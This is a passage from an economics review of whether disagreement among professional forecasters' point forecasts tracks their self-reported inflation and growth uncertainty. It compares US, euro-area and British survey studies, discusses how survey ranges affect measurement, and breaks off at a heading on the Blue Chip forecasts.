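Whether disagreement is a good proxy for uncertainty depends on both the correlation between them, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, and the slope of that line. If disagreement doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 whenever uncertainty rises from 0.80 to 0.88, the correlation is perfect but the slope is only 0.16. Someone relying on disagreement would correctly infer that uncertainty had risen but greatly overestimate the increase.

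Disagreement and individual uncertainty can also be highly correlated because both shrink as the target year runs out. They will tend to move together in any sample that mixes forecasts made in February with forecasts made in November.

Point forecasts are also an imperfect guide to what panelists believe. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, found that SPF panelists summarize their distributions in different ways. Their point forecasts tend to be more optimistic than the center of their own distributions, and panelists who show this pattern in one survey tend to show it in the next. Part of the spread in point forecasts therefore reflects how panelists habitually report their beliefs.

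### From changing ranges to a variance

The density forecasts also have problems, starting with the survey form. *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty* (Giordani and Söderlind, 2000) lists the ranges that the survey offered for inflation up to the 1990s, and *The Role of Macroeconomic and Policy Uncertainty in Density Forecast Dispersion* (Li and Tay, 2021) describes the 2014 change to these ranges.

| Surveys | Number of ranges | Width (points) | Lowest range | Highest range |
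|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 Q4 to 1973 Q1 | 15 | 1 | below −3 | 10 or more |
| 1973 Q2 to 1974 Q3 | 15 | 1 | below −1 | 12 or more |
| 1974 Q4 to 1981 Q2 | 15 | 1 | below 3 | 16 or more |
| 1981 Q3 to 1985 Q1 | 6 | 2 | below 4 | 12 or more |
| 1985 Q2 to 1991 Q4 | 6 | 2 | below 2 | 10 or more |
| 1992 Q1 to 2013 Q4 | 10 | 1 | below 0 | 8 or more |
| From 2014 Q1 | 10 | 0.5 | below 0 | 4 or more |

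In the first quarter of 1985, the panel put 60 percent of its probability in the lowest range, below 4 percent, so the responses gave almost no information about spread. Giordani and Söderlind dropped that year. They also used only first-quarter surveys, because the horizons of the density questions in other quarters appear unreliable before mid-1981. This left them 30 observations from three decades.

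They also thought that the midpoint method overstates the variance. The panel's histograms are roughly bell-shaped, so within each range more of the probability should lie on the side nearer the mean. They instead fitted a normal distribution, using least squares to choose the mean and standard deviation that best matched the reported probabilities for each range. For the invented forecaster of the first section, who put 20, 50, 20 and 10 percent in four half-point ranges, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.37, compared with 0.44 from midpoints. In the real data, the two methods differed most in the 1980s, when the ranges were few and wide.

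D'Amico and Orphanides showed that the fitted normal distribution fails when a panelist uses only one or two ranges. If a panelist's beliefs are normally distributed around 3 percent with a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points, the exact answer on a form with one-point ranges is a 5 percent probability between 1 and 2, 45 percent in each of the next two ranges, and 5 percent between 4 and 5. A panelist who rounds to multiples of ten has to report each 5 as either 0 or 10.

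| Answer in four one-point ranges (percent) | Midpoint | Midpoint with Sheppard's correction | Fitted normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 45, 45, 5 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 10, 40, 40, 10 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0, 50, 50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 |

A normal distribution fitted to the exact response gives the right answer, but one fitted to the rounded response gives 0.78 or zero, depending on the rounding. It gives zero for the even split because the fit keeps improving as the curve narrows around the boundary at 3 percent. Averaging such zeros into the panel's uncertainty would lower it, most of all in calm periods and at short horizons, when many forecasters use only two ranges.

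D'Amico and Orphanides dealt with this by treating the variance of anyone who used one or two ranges as small but unknown. They fitted a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for quantities that cannot be negative) to the other panelists' variances, taking account of how many people had used only one or two ranges, and calculated average uncertainty from the fitted curve. Li and Tay measured each panelist's uncertainty by the width of the interval containing the central 90 percent of his or her probability, instead of by the variance. This method doesn't require guessing where the open-ended ranges stop, but the width can't be calculated if one of those ranges holds more than 5 percent of the probability.

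These choices seem to affect the level of measured uncertainty more than the timing of its changes. After fitting the gamma distribution, D'Amico and Orphanides got very similar averages from midpoints and fitted normals, and somewhat higher ones from spreading probability evenly within ranges, but the three series moved in much the same way. Giordani and Söderlind repeated their analysis with two-point ranges throughout, and all their main findings held. So the choice of method probably does not explain why the studies disagree.

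The ranges themselves may influence panelists' answers, and no method of calculation can correct for this. Li and Tay found that the average spread of the density forecasts dropped systematically when the inflation ranges narrowed in 2014. They worry that this is a framing effect, with panelists taking a cue from the form about how wide a sensible answer should be, so the drop in stated uncertainty may have had nothing to do with inflation.

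### Individual or pooled uncertainty

Giordani and Söderlind gave the most favorable verdict on disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They compared it with average individual uncertainty and pooled uncertainty. Disagreement is zero when all forecasters share the same information and model, even if they are all uncertain. Average individual uncertainty is easier to interpret, but they objected that it ignores disagreement. To argue for pooling, they gave the example of a patient who gets different diagnoses from two doctors and is uncertain however confident the doctors are.

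Giordani and Söderlind also changed how the components were calculated, because a few extreme answers had a large effect. They measured disagreement as half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the panelists' mean forecasts, which equals the standard deviation if the forecasts are normally distributed. The square of this measure averaged 0.35 between 1969 and 1999, compared with 0.66 for the ordinary variance, and fluctuated about half as much from year to year. They suggest that the use of the ordinary variance probably explains the very large swings in disagreement that Zarnowitz and Lambros found. Swings caused by a few outliers would also weaken any relation between disagreement and average uncertainty, unless uncertainty moved with them. The revised measure is less sensitive to outliers, but it also leaves out dissent that some readers would want to count.

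With these measures, disagreement had a correlation of 0.85 with pooled uncertainty and 0.46 with the median panelist's uncertainty. The favorable verdict depends on the higher figure, but much of that correlation arises because pooled uncertainty is the sum of individual uncertainty and disagreement. In this sample the two components, measured as variances, fluctuated by almost equal amounts, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.27. Two uncorrelated series that fluctuate equally each have a correlation of about 0.7 with their sum. If the two series have a correlation of 0.46 with each other, each has a correlation of 0.85 with the sum, so the higher figure adds almost no evidence beyond the lower one.

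The pooled distribution, which is the average of the individual distributions, may still be the relevant one for some purposes. Giordani and Söderlind argue this with a model of asset prices in which investors hold different beliefs. Suppose an asset pays one dollar if inflation exceeds 4 percent, and two equally rich investors put the chance at 10 and 30 percent. If both have logarithmic utility (a standard assumption about how people value extra consumption), the asset is priced as if everyone believed the chance was 20 percent. Prices then depend on the pooled distribution. This result is exact only for logarithmic utility. If investors are more averse to risk than that, the price also depends on how far apart their beliefs are.

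A researcher studying how unsure investors feel would need the individual measure, but might reasonably prefer the pooled one for explaining bond prices. Pooling also double-counts disagreement if panelists have already allowed for their own misjudgments. Giordani and Söderlind accepted this objection in principle but thought that the forecasters in their sample had been overconfident. The published version of their paper, *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty* (2003), extended the data to 2001 and concluded that disagreement was a better proxy than earlier work had indicated, with similar results for output growth.

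### The effect of inflation on both measures

D'Amico and Orphanides found less support for disagreement as a measure of uncertainty in quarterly data from late 1968 to early 2006. The correlation between disagreement and average individual uncertainty was 0.39. It was 0.37 when they kept only regular panelists and about 0.4 after seasonal adjustment, so neither panel turnover nor the changing forecast horizon seems to explain the low correlation.

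Even that modest correlation may be largely due to inflation. Expected inflation had a correlation of 0.66 with disagreement and 0.47 with average uncertainty. Both measures were higher in the inflationary years, so they would tend to move together even if they were otherwise unrelated. The three published correlations imply that controlling linearly for expected inflation reduces the correlation between disagreement and uncertainty to only about 0.12. The same calculation with Giordani and Söderlind's figures gives about 0.2. If inflation makes the future harder to predict, this calculation removes some of the relation that users of the proxy want to capture. Even so, someone who already knows the inflation forecast learns little more about uncertainty from disagreement.

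The two series also ended at different levels. Disagreement rose somewhat in the 1970s and then gradually fell below its earlier level. Average individual uncertainty also rose and fell, but by the early 2000s it had only returned to about where it was at the start of the survey. Someone who looked only at the point forecasts would have concluded that inflation had become easier to predict than in the late 1960s, although the panelists were about as unsure as their predecessors.

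Giordani and Söderlind checked whether panelists whose forecasts were far from the median were less certain than others in the same survey. The correlation between distance from the median and individual uncertainty averaged 0.02, ranging from −0.29 to 0.41 across years. On average, people with unusual forecasts were as sure of themselves as everyone else. This rules out reading an unusual forecast as a sign of doubt, but it does not settle whether a panel as a whole becomes less certain when its forecasts spread out.

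### Horizon, variable and period

Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, used the survey's density forecasts to test their model, in which individual uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variance of common shocks. The model implies that disagreement is a better measure of uncertainty when the economy is stable and the forecast horizon is short, and they report direct evidence for the model. If they are right, two researchers using the same survey can reach different conclusions about disagreement because one sample covers calmer years or shorter horizons than the other.

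Factors other than an unstable economy can also weaken the relation between disagreement and uncertainty. In their equation, uncertainty rises one for one with disagreement. If the variance of common shocks changes independently of disagreement, the observations scatter more widely around the line, but its slope is still 1. Noise in measured disagreement would flatten the line, and the early surveys were noisy because they included outlying answers and the panel shrank from around 60 people to fewer than 30 at times. The line would also be flatter if panelists left their own possible misjudgments out of their density forecasts. And because the survey switched to two-point ranges in 1981 and switched back in 1992, samples from different periods also differ in how well uncertainty can be measured.

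Li and Tay avoided the worst of these problems by starting in 1992, when the definitions stabilized. They used all the density forecasts up to 2016 for inflation and real output growth, about 6,700 observations from some 160 forecasters, at horizons from the current quarter to seven quarters ahead. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the density medians and found that it was not related to average individual uncertainty for either variable.

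The relation should have been closer under Lahiri and Sheng's argument, because inflation was low and fairly steady for most of those 25 years. But the sample also includes the financial crisis and horizons of nearly two years, which may have weakened it. Li and Tay also tested stated uncertainty alongside indices of economic and policy uncertainty, so it had to explain disagreement that the indices did not. Steady inflation may itself have weakened the relation. If the rise and fall of inflation produced much of the earlier comovement, a sample without such a swing should show less of it. That would not explain the result for output.

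### Why the verdicts differ

The studies' estimates for inflation differ less than their conclusions do. Giordani and Söderlind found a correlation of 0.46 between disagreement and individual uncertainty, and D'Amico and Orphanides found one of about 0.4. Thirty annual observations are too few to distinguish between these correlations. Even if the years were independent, an estimate of 0.46 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

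Giordani and Söderlind were more optimistic about disagreement mainly because they thought pooled uncertainty mattered most for asset prices, and because point forecasts are much easier to obtain than density forecasts. D'Amico and Orphanides used density forecasts to check how much information is lost when a researcher has only point forecasts. The correlation of 0.39 between disagreement and average individual uncertainty leaves about 85 percent of the variation in average uncertainty unexplained. The two-year term premium, the extra return that investors require for holding longer-term bonds, had a correlation of 0.59 with average individual uncertainty but only 0.25 with disagreement. A researcher with only the point forecasts would therefore have found a much weaker link between inflation uncertainty and bond prices, although D'Amico and Orphanides add that the measures move together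 too much to separate their effects precisely. These results count against Giordani and Söderlind's argument from asset prices, but they do not test the pooled measure directly.

Robert Rich and Joseph Tracy published another test in 2010, using matched point and density forecasts. They used both variances and entropy, which depends on how evenly a panelist spreads probability over the ranges. Li and Tay group Rich and Tracy's paper with Zarnowitz and Lambros, Giordani and Söderlind, and two studies by Boero, Smith and Wallis. They say the general answer to whether disagreement can explain individual uncertainty is mostly "no".

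All these studies test disagreement against density forecasts, which may themselves be poor measures of uncertainty. Li and Tay give the example of an overconfident forecaster who always reports a narrow distribution. If many panelists reported much the same shape every quarter, their stated uncertainty would barely change, and no proxy could track it. Clements and colleagues suggest that some respondents may instead choose their probabilities to make sure the outcome falls comfortably within their likely range. Li and Tay found little sign that stated uncertainty responded to general economic uncertainty, whereas disagreement did, especially at longer horizons. The lack of correlation between disagreement and stated uncertainty in their sample could therefore be due to flaws in the density forecasts as much as in disagreement.

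None of these samples extends beyond 2016, so they don't cover the pandemic or the inflation that followed it. Those years would be a demanding test, since disagreement is supposed to miss the uncertainty caused by a large common shock. The ranges could again make uncertainty hard to measure. The form introduced in 2014 puts every inflation rate of 4 percent or more in a single open range, so a panelist who feared 9 percent inflation would give the same answer as one who feared 5 percent.

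## Disagreement and self-reported uncertainty in Europe

European surveys allow a cleaner comparison of disagreement and uncertainty in some respects. The ECB SPF kept the ranges for its density forecasts half a percentage point wide throughout the years compared in the studies below, so changes in width cannot have affected measured uncertainty. It also asks about periods ending a fixed time ahead, as the Bank of England's survey has done since May 2006, so disagreement and uncertainty do not shrink merely because the end of the target year is approaching. However, the European data begin only in the late 1990s and include no inflation like that of the 1970s until 2021.

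### The euro area before and after 2007

Rich, Song and Tracy (2012), in *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*, compared disagreement with self-reported uncertainty in the ECB SPF from 1999 to 2011. Joshua Abel joined them for the version published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2016. They used forecasts of inflation and output growth for the year ahead and the year after, and kept only respondents who gave both a point forecast and a density forecast for the same target. That left 44 to 51 respondents in an average quarter.

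They measured uncertainty in two ways. The first rearranges Wallis's formula to get average individual uncertainty. They averaged the panel's density forecasts, fitted a smooth curve to the result to get the pooled variance, and subtracted the variance of the point forecasts. For the second, they calculated the interquartile range of each person's density forecast and used the median across the panel. With this method, they measured disagreement by the interquartile range of the point forecasts.

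Subtracting disagreement from the fitted pooled variance can give a misleading estimate of uncertainty when one answer is extreme. In the second quarter of 2003, a single respondent forecast inflation of −1.0 percent for the more distant year, while everyone else was between 1.25 and 2.5 percent. Disagreement jumped, the pooled variance barely moved, and the remainder fell, as if the panel had become more confident. Rich and colleagues dropped that observation. They also dropped the year-ahead growth forecasts from the first quarter of 2009, when the lowest range on the form was "−1 percent or less" and the panel put over 60 percent of its probability there. Those densities looked narrow only because the form had no lower ranges to cover the recession that people expected.

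Their correlations for inflation were as follows.

| Method | Target | 1999 to 2011 | 1999 to mid-2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Year ahead | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| Subtraction | Following year | 0.29 | −0.37 |
| Interquartile ranges | Year ahead | 0.17 | −0.51 |
| Interquartile ranges | Following year | 0.14 | −0.53 |

For growth, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 in the full sample and from −0.10 to 0.24 in the data up to mid-2007. Disagreement accounted for at most 20 percent of the variation in uncertainty, and Rich and colleagues concluded that it is not a valid proxy.

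The negative correlations are surprising. The interquartile method gave the most negative figures and involves no subtraction, so they cannot all be artifacts of subtraction, which makes any error in measured disagreement enter uncertainty with the opposite sign. Chance is not an obvious explanation either, because the two interquartile estimates are more than two and a half standard errors below zero, although 34 overlapping forecasts are a small sample. In the calm years before the financial crisis, a slightly wider spread of inflation forecasts more often than not went with less uncertainty.

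Including data from the crisis made the correlations positive because both measures rose. Disagreement spiked during the recession but had returned to its usual range by 2011, while uncertainty climbed from 2007 and stayed high.

### When disagreement was informative

Studies of the Bank of England's survey reached opposite conclusions for different periods. Gianna Boero, Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis found that disagreement was of little use as a proxy for uncertainty from 1996 to 2005. They repeated the exercise on the 27 surveys from May 2006 to November 2012 in *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters' Uncertainty* (2014). For each respondent, they fitted a normal distribution to the reported probabilities, or a triangular one if the respondent had used only two ranges. They then compared average individual uncertainty with Giordani and Söderlind's outlier-resistant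 measure of disagreement, calculated here from the point forecasts.

| Horizon | Inflation | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 3 years | 0.62 | 0.81 |

These correlations are much higher than any in the euro-area study because of the financial crisis. For the first two years both measures were low and nearly flat, as they had been in the earlier sample, and then both rose sharply. Uncertainty reached a local peak in February 2009, after the Bank had cut its interest rate by three percentage points since the survey three months earlier. Boero and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful proxy when it fluctuates a lot, but that its small quarter-to-quarter movements are not informative enough about uncertainty. They think this also explains why the US results were favorable in samples dominated by the inflation of the 1970s and unfavorable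 in longer ones.

This reading seems sensible, though the British evidence for it amounts to little more than a single observation. Two series that are mostly flat and then jump together will be highly correlated even if their smaller movements are unrelated. Uncertainty also rose proportionately less than disagreement, so the spread of forecasts overstated the increase in uncertainty.

A longer sample supports the idea that the correlation comes from large shifts. *Five dimensions of the uncertainty–disagreement linkage* (Glas, 2020) used ECB SPF data from 1999 to 2018 and found that disagreement was generally a poor proxy for uncertainty. It also found that the relation was weaker within the periods before and after the outbreak of the Great Recession than across the whole sample, so part of the full-sample correlation must reflect the difference between the two periods.

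Glas also varied the method and found that the strength of the link between disagreement and uncertainty depended on the dispersion statistic, the variable, the horizon, and whether disagreement was measured from the point forecasts or from the means of the density forecasts. The assumed shape of the individual distributions mattered little, as D'Amico and Orphanides also found for the United States. A researcher who reports one correlation for the euro area has therefore made several choices that could have changed it.

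### Lasting differences in stated uncertainty

All these studies compare panel averages. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, instead followed individual ECB panelists from 1999 to 2017, using their year-ahead forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. They measured each forecaster's uncertainty by the interquartile range of that person's density forecast. They also measured disagreement for each forecaster, as the average absolute distance between that person's point forecast and everyone else's. With forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 percent, the middle forecaster has an average distance of 1 percentage point and the other two have 1.5.

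Each quarter, they sorted the panel into four equal groups by stated uncertainty. If people moved between groups at random, 25 percent of any group would still be in it a quarter later. Depending on the variable, 74 to 77 percent of the most uncertain group stayed there, as did 62 to 66 percent of the least uncertain group. Distance from other forecasters was much less persistent, with 33 to 42 percent staying in the top or bottom group.

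Rich and Tracy then split the variation in each measure into fixed differences between forecasters, effects of each quarter on the whole panel, and a remainder. The table gives the percentage of variation due to each of the first two.

| Measure | Due to | Growth | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | Forecaster | 48 | 46 | 39 |
| Stated uncertainty | Quarter | 8 | 11 | 12 |
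| Distance from others' point forecasts | Forecaster | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Distance from others' point forecasts | Quarter | 44 | 29 | 36 |

The width of a density forecast is easier to predict from who made it than from when it was made, even though the period includes the financial crisis and the euro-area debt crisis.

British forecasters also differ persistently in how uncertain they say they are. Boero and colleagues ranked 17 regular respondents by stated uncertainty in every survey and measured how similar the rankings were over time, on a scale from 0 (random order) to 1 (the same order every time). The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.47 for inflation and growth at three horizons. Random rankings would score above 0.07 only about 1 percent of the time. They then averaged each person's rank over time for each variable and horizon, and the six resulting rankings had a similarity score of 0.88.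 Forecasters who were more uncertain than others about inflation next year were therefore usually also more uncertain about growth three years ahead.

Such differences could reflect real differences in uncertainty, since an institution with worse information or a model that has made larger errors may be right to report a wider distribution. But forecasting inflation and forecasting growth require different information, so the near-identical rankings suggest a general habit of giving wide or narrow answers. Part of this habit comes from how respondents produce their probabilities. Boero and colleagues noticed that a few seemed to use a standard formula, and forecasters who do this typically set the variance from their own recent errors. Most of the others appear to rely on judgment and round heavily, as almost two thirds of all the probabilities in the survey were multiples of five.

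### Unusual forecasts and confident forecasters

Forecasters whose predictions are far from the rest of the panel's are not necessarily less certain than the others. In the ECB data, distance from other point forecasts explained less than 1 percent of the variation in individual uncertainty for every variable. Boero and colleagues likewise found only small correlations, of mixed sign, between forecasters' relative uncertainty and how optimistic or pessimistic their predictions were. These results match the near-zero average correlation that Giordani and Söderlind found in the United States.

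Rich and Tracy also tried a broader measure of distance, which compares two density forecasts percentile by percentile and averages the gaps. Suppose one forecaster spreads probability evenly between 1.5 and 2.5 percent and another between 1 and 3. Both point forecasts are 2, so the ordinary distance is zero, but the broader distance is 0.25. This measure did better, explaining 5 to 10 percent of individual uncertainty. That is partly by construction, because a forecaster with an unusually wide density is far from the others for that reason alone. The measure also requires density forecasts, not just point forecasts.

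They take these results as further evidence against disagreement as a proxy. But the figures for point forecasts are weaker evidence against it than they appear. The proxy is meant to track the uncertainty of the whole panel over time, and movements common to the panel make up only about a tenth of the variation in individual uncertainty. For inflation, even a perfect correlation between the panel-wide movements of the two measures would have explained only about 3 percent of the variation in individual uncertainty. The published figure is 0.5 percent, none of which comes from differences between forecasters within a quarter. A rough calculation from the published shares gives a panel-level correlation of about 0.4, close to the US estimates.

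When Rich and Tracy looked separately at two calmer periods, 1999 to 2007 and 2010 to 2017, they found no relation between point forecasts of inflation and uncertainty in either. The correlation in the full sample must have come from 2008 and 2009 and from the contrast between the two calmer periods, much as the results of Glas and of Boero, Smith and Wallis would suggest.

### When different people answer

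If forecasters differ persistently in how much uncertainty they report, the panel's average uncertainty depends on who responds. Suppose 19 members of a panel of 20 always report a variance of 0.25 and the other always reports 2.25. The average is 0.35. If that forecaster skips a round, the average falls to 0.25, a drop of almost 30 percent, even though no forecaster has become more certain.

Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) document irregular participation in the ECB SPF in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*. More than 130 forecasters have taken part since 1999, over half of them irregularly. Even the 16 with the fullest records each missed at least one quarter. Absences do not look random, since forecasters who answer less often tend to make larger errors, and the panel is least stable in periods of economic stress. An apparent jump in uncertainty during a crisis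 may therefore reflect both a real change in beliefs and a change in who answered.

Combined survey forecasts are usually simple averages of the responses received. Johnson and colleagues instead estimate absent forecasters' views from the forecasts of those who responded, using a correlation between forecasters that the researchers set themselves (0.99 in the main results). The higher the assumed correlation, the more of an absent forecaster's weight passes to the others. The model also widens the combined distribution to allow for the missing information. Over 57 quarters of inflation forecasts, this method reduced the typical error of the combined point forecast by about 8 percent compared with simple averaging. It improved the density forecasts by much more, chiefly during the pandemic and the inflation surge. But the model also learns how much weight to give each forecaster, so these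 gains do not show how much turnover alone worsens the forecasts.

Turnover among forecasters could distort the relation between disagreement and uncertainty in either direction. If an absent forecaster would have given an extreme point forecast and a wide density, disagreement and average uncertainty both fall. If the point forecast would have been extreme but the density narrow, disagreement falls and average uncertainty rises. Since forecasters' distance from the consensus is almost unrelated to their confidence in practice, the two effects should roughly cancel over a long sample and leave mostly noise.

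Changes in panel membership do little to explain the weak correlations between disagreement and self-reported uncertainty. Glas found that allowing for entry and exit made little difference to his results, and Abel, Rich, Song and Tracy reached a similar conclusion about theirs. Such changes can still distort comparisons between two consecutive surveys, so Boero and colleagues recommend comparing only the forecasters who answered both. Even then, the same identification number may not always represent the same forecaster. One British institution reported the highest uncertainty in the panel for ten surveys in a row, missed the November 2008 survey, and returned with narrower distributions and a different pattern of rounding. Boero and colleagues suspect that it had changed its staff, model or methods.

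### Horizons of one to five years

The two measures also behave differently as the forecast horizon lengthens. Binder, McElroy and Sheng, in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, calculated both from the ECB SPF at one, two and five years ahead, over 71 quarters. Average uncertainty nearly always increased with the horizon, but disagreement sometimes increased, sometimes decreased, and sometimes was highest at two years.

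They then tested how well the one-year value and the difference between the two-year and one-year values predict the five-year figure. The table shows the percentage of the variation in the five-year figure that these two predictors explained.

| | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 91 | 85 | 89 |
| Disagreement | 36 | 5 | 54 |

In the third quarter of 2009, the variance of growth forecasts across the panel was 0.61 at the one-year horizon and 0.07 at the five-year horizon. Forecasters disagreed widely about the recovery, but most expected growth to return eventually to around 1.8 percent. Uncertainty did not shrink in the same way at the five-year horizon. Models in which forecasters rely on old information imply this pattern for a variable that returns to a shared long-run mean. Unemployment in the euro area is more persistent and tends less strongly to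 return to a fixed level, and disagreement about it grew steadily with the horizon.

The close fit between stated uncertainty at different horizons should be read with some caution. Stated uncertainty rose at every horizon in the Great Recession and stayed high, and series that share one lasting shift will predict each other well. The same people also answer at all horizons, so their habits affect every series. Individuals are less consistent than the average, since only about 70 percent of forecasters were more uncertain about inflation two years ahead than one year ahead. But these points do not make disagreement a better measure. It covers the same recession and largely the same people, yet disagreement at one horizon was still a poor guide to disagreement at another.

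### Since the inflation of 2021–23

Glas's comparison ends in 2018 and Rich and Tracy's in 2017, both before the largest swing in inflation since the euro began. Newer work has examined stated uncertainty during that swing, but not whether disagreement tracked that uncertainty. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, found that the distance of expected inflation from the ECB's 2 percent target explains about 70 percent of the variation in average individual variance in the ECB SPF. This variance is flat when expected inflation is below the target and rises by roughly 0.86 for each percentage point above it.

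Inflation is generally more volatile when it is high, partly because energy prices drive it, and Vansteenberghe thinks this accounts for most of the pattern. He suggests the pattern may also arise because the public cannot tell whether a central bank is deliberately tolerating a temporary overshoot or letting its target drift, but he cannot separate the two causes with his data.

He also points out that Abel and colleagues found no link between uncertainty and the level of expected inflation in a sample that lay almost entirely on the side of the target where that relationship is flat. The same point applies to disagreement, because in most of the years that European researchers have studied, there was little to change inflation uncertainty and so little variation for disagreement to track.

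The surge should have provided a better test, but the survey form again limited what could be measured. A companion paper, *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2026), notes that the consensus peaked at 5.1 percent while inflation reached 10.6, and that the top range on the form covered everything above 5. For a forecaster who put half the probability between 4.5 and 5 percent and half in the open range, the midpoint method gives a standard deviation of 0.38 percentage points if the analyst closes that range at 6 percent, and 1.53 if the analyst closes it at 10.62, the highest inflation rate on record for the euro area. Vansteenberghe treats the measured uncertainty of 2022 and 2023 as only an order of magnitude. The ECB revised the ranges in late 2024, after inflation had come down, and the new top range starts at 4.8 percent.

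### Europe and the United States compared

In the long US samples, the correlations between disagreement and individual uncertainty were 0.39 and 0.46. They ranged from 0.13 to 0.46 in the euro area for 1999 to 2011, and from 0.54 to 0.81 in Britain for 2006 to 2012. The results differ more between periods within Europe than between Europe and the United States, and they probably vary mainly because they cover different periods. The long US samples include the rise and fall of inflation in the 1970s and 1980s, which moved both measures. Li and Tay's US sample starts in 1992, after that swing, and shows no relation between them, as in the euro area's calmer years.

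The crisis alone does not explain the difference between the British and euro-area results, because both panels covered it. The British sample was half as long as that of Rich, Song and Tracy, so the crisis had more influence on its results, and it ended before disagreement and uncertainty could diverge over a long aftermath. Method may also have contributed. Boero, Smith and Wallis averaged individual variances directly, whereas one of the euro-area methods obtained uncertainty by subtraction, which tends to lower its correlation with disagreement.

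The choice of variable explains less, because in the euro area the link between disagreement and self-reported uncertainty was stronger for inflation under one method and for growth under the other. The changing ranges and shrinking horizons of the US survey cannot explain the weak links in Europe, because the main European tests had neither problem.

Lahiri and Sheng's argument that disagreement is more reliable when the forecasting environment is stable is compatible with the European results, even though the correlation in Britain and the euro area was higher once the unstable years were included. Their equation concerns how much of uncertainty disagreement accounts for, while a correlation measures whether the two move together. In a quiet period, disagreement could make up most of a forecaster's uncertainty and still be uncorrelated with it, because neither changes by more than the noise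 in the survey. In a crisis, both can jump even as common shocks widen the gap between them. A researcher can therefore treat a large rise in disagreement as evidence that uncertainty has risen sharply, but can't use it to determine how large the increase was or, judging by the euro area after 2009, when it ended.

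## Does disagreement predict later forecast errors?

Studies that compare disagreement with density forecasts rely on forecasters' own assessments of their uncertainty. Forecast errors provide a check that does not depend on those assessments. If disagreement is a sign of uncertainty, forecasts should be less accurate, on average, when forecasters disagree more.

Disagreement could predict larger errors in the consensus forecast or in a typical panel member's forecast. Arithmetic partly guarantees the second relationship, but not the first.

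### The consensus and the typical forecaster

Suppose the consensus missed inflation by 1 percentage point in each of two years, and forecasters' disagreement, measured as the variance of their forecasts, was 0.2 in the first year and 1.2 in the second. The consensus error did not change, so disagreement did not predict it. But the panel's average squared error equals the squared consensus error plus disagreement, so it rose from 1.2 to 2.2. A researcher who compared disagreement with the errors of individual forecasters would conclude that it had predicted them well.

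The larger individual errors matter to someone who has to follow one forecaster picked at random. But most people who use disagreement measures want to know whether the economy has become harder to predict. The consensus error tests this better, because averaging removes much of the error specific to each forecaster.

By the same arithmetic, a regression of the panel's average squared error on disagreement would have a slope of about 1 even if disagreement contained no information about the consensus error. A positive slope is therefore evidence that disagreement predicts something about the economy only if it is clearly greater than 1.

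### How the tests work

The simplest test is to regress the squared or absolute error of each consensus forecast on disagreement at the time of the forecast. Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would do rather badly in this test, because a very uncertain forecast can turn out exactly right by luck, and a single error is weak evidence of how large the error might have been.

For example, suppose that forecast errors are normally distributed, with a variance of 0.5 in calm years and 1.5 in turbulent ones, and that calm and turbulent years are equally common. Even if disagreement equaled the true variance every year, its correlation with squared errors would be only about 0.30 in a large sample. A higher variance in the turbulent years would raise the correlation, but as long as errors are normal with a known variance each year, the r-squared (the share of variation explained) cannot exceed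 one third. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that disagreement is useless, and a very strong one needs an explanation.

Other tests model the variance of the errors directly. They build on the ARCH model that Robert Engle published in 1982, in which the variance expected now depends on the size of recent errors. With disagreement added, a simple version is

error variance = a + b × latest known squared error + c × disagreement

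With a = 0.2, b = 0.3 and c = 1, a recent miss of 2 points and disagreement of 0.5 imply a variance of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.9. Researchers choose the values of a, b and c that make the observed errors most likely, then check whether c is positive. This can be a stricter test than the simple regression because it accounts for past errors. Large errors tend to follow one another, and forecasters may well disagree more after a surprise, so disagreement could precede large errors without adding any information beyond that in past errors.

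### The Livingston forecasts

In one of the first comparisons, William Bomberger and William Frazer (1981) reported an r-squared of 0.77 between dispersion and forecast errors in the Livingston survey's inflation forecasts. That is more than twice the maximum of one third for single squared errors. A figure this high can result from averaging errors over several dates, which averages out much of the chance variation, or from using individual forecasters' errors, which mathematically include disagreement.

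The usual objection to this result is that serial correlation can also produce it. Errors are serially correlated when errors at neighboring dates are similar. If forecasters underpredict inflation for most of a decade while their forecasts also drift apart, the decade's twenty half-yearly surveys are closer to one observation than to twenty. A standard significance test that ignores serial correlation treats each survey as independent evidence.

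Bomberger returned to the subject in 1996, analyzing how the variance of the Livingston errors changed over time. He argued that this variance rose with disagreement, so disagreement was a usable measure of uncertainty even though the two concepts differ. Robert Rich and J. S. Butler replied in 1998 that the result depended on how Bomberger had specified his model and was not robust enough for researchers to use disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty. Bomberger defended his conclusion in a rejoinder the following year.

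With data like these, the results depend heavily on how the variance equation is specified. Leaving out the constant a, for instance, makes a positive c almost inevitable, because a variance has to be positive and disagreement may be the only variable left to explain it. If the equation includes past errors, the data give little guidance on whether they or disagreement explain the variance, since both are high in an inflationary decade. Both sides also used the same survey and the same few inflationary episodes, a limitation that better econometrics could not have removed.

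### The Blue Chip forecasts

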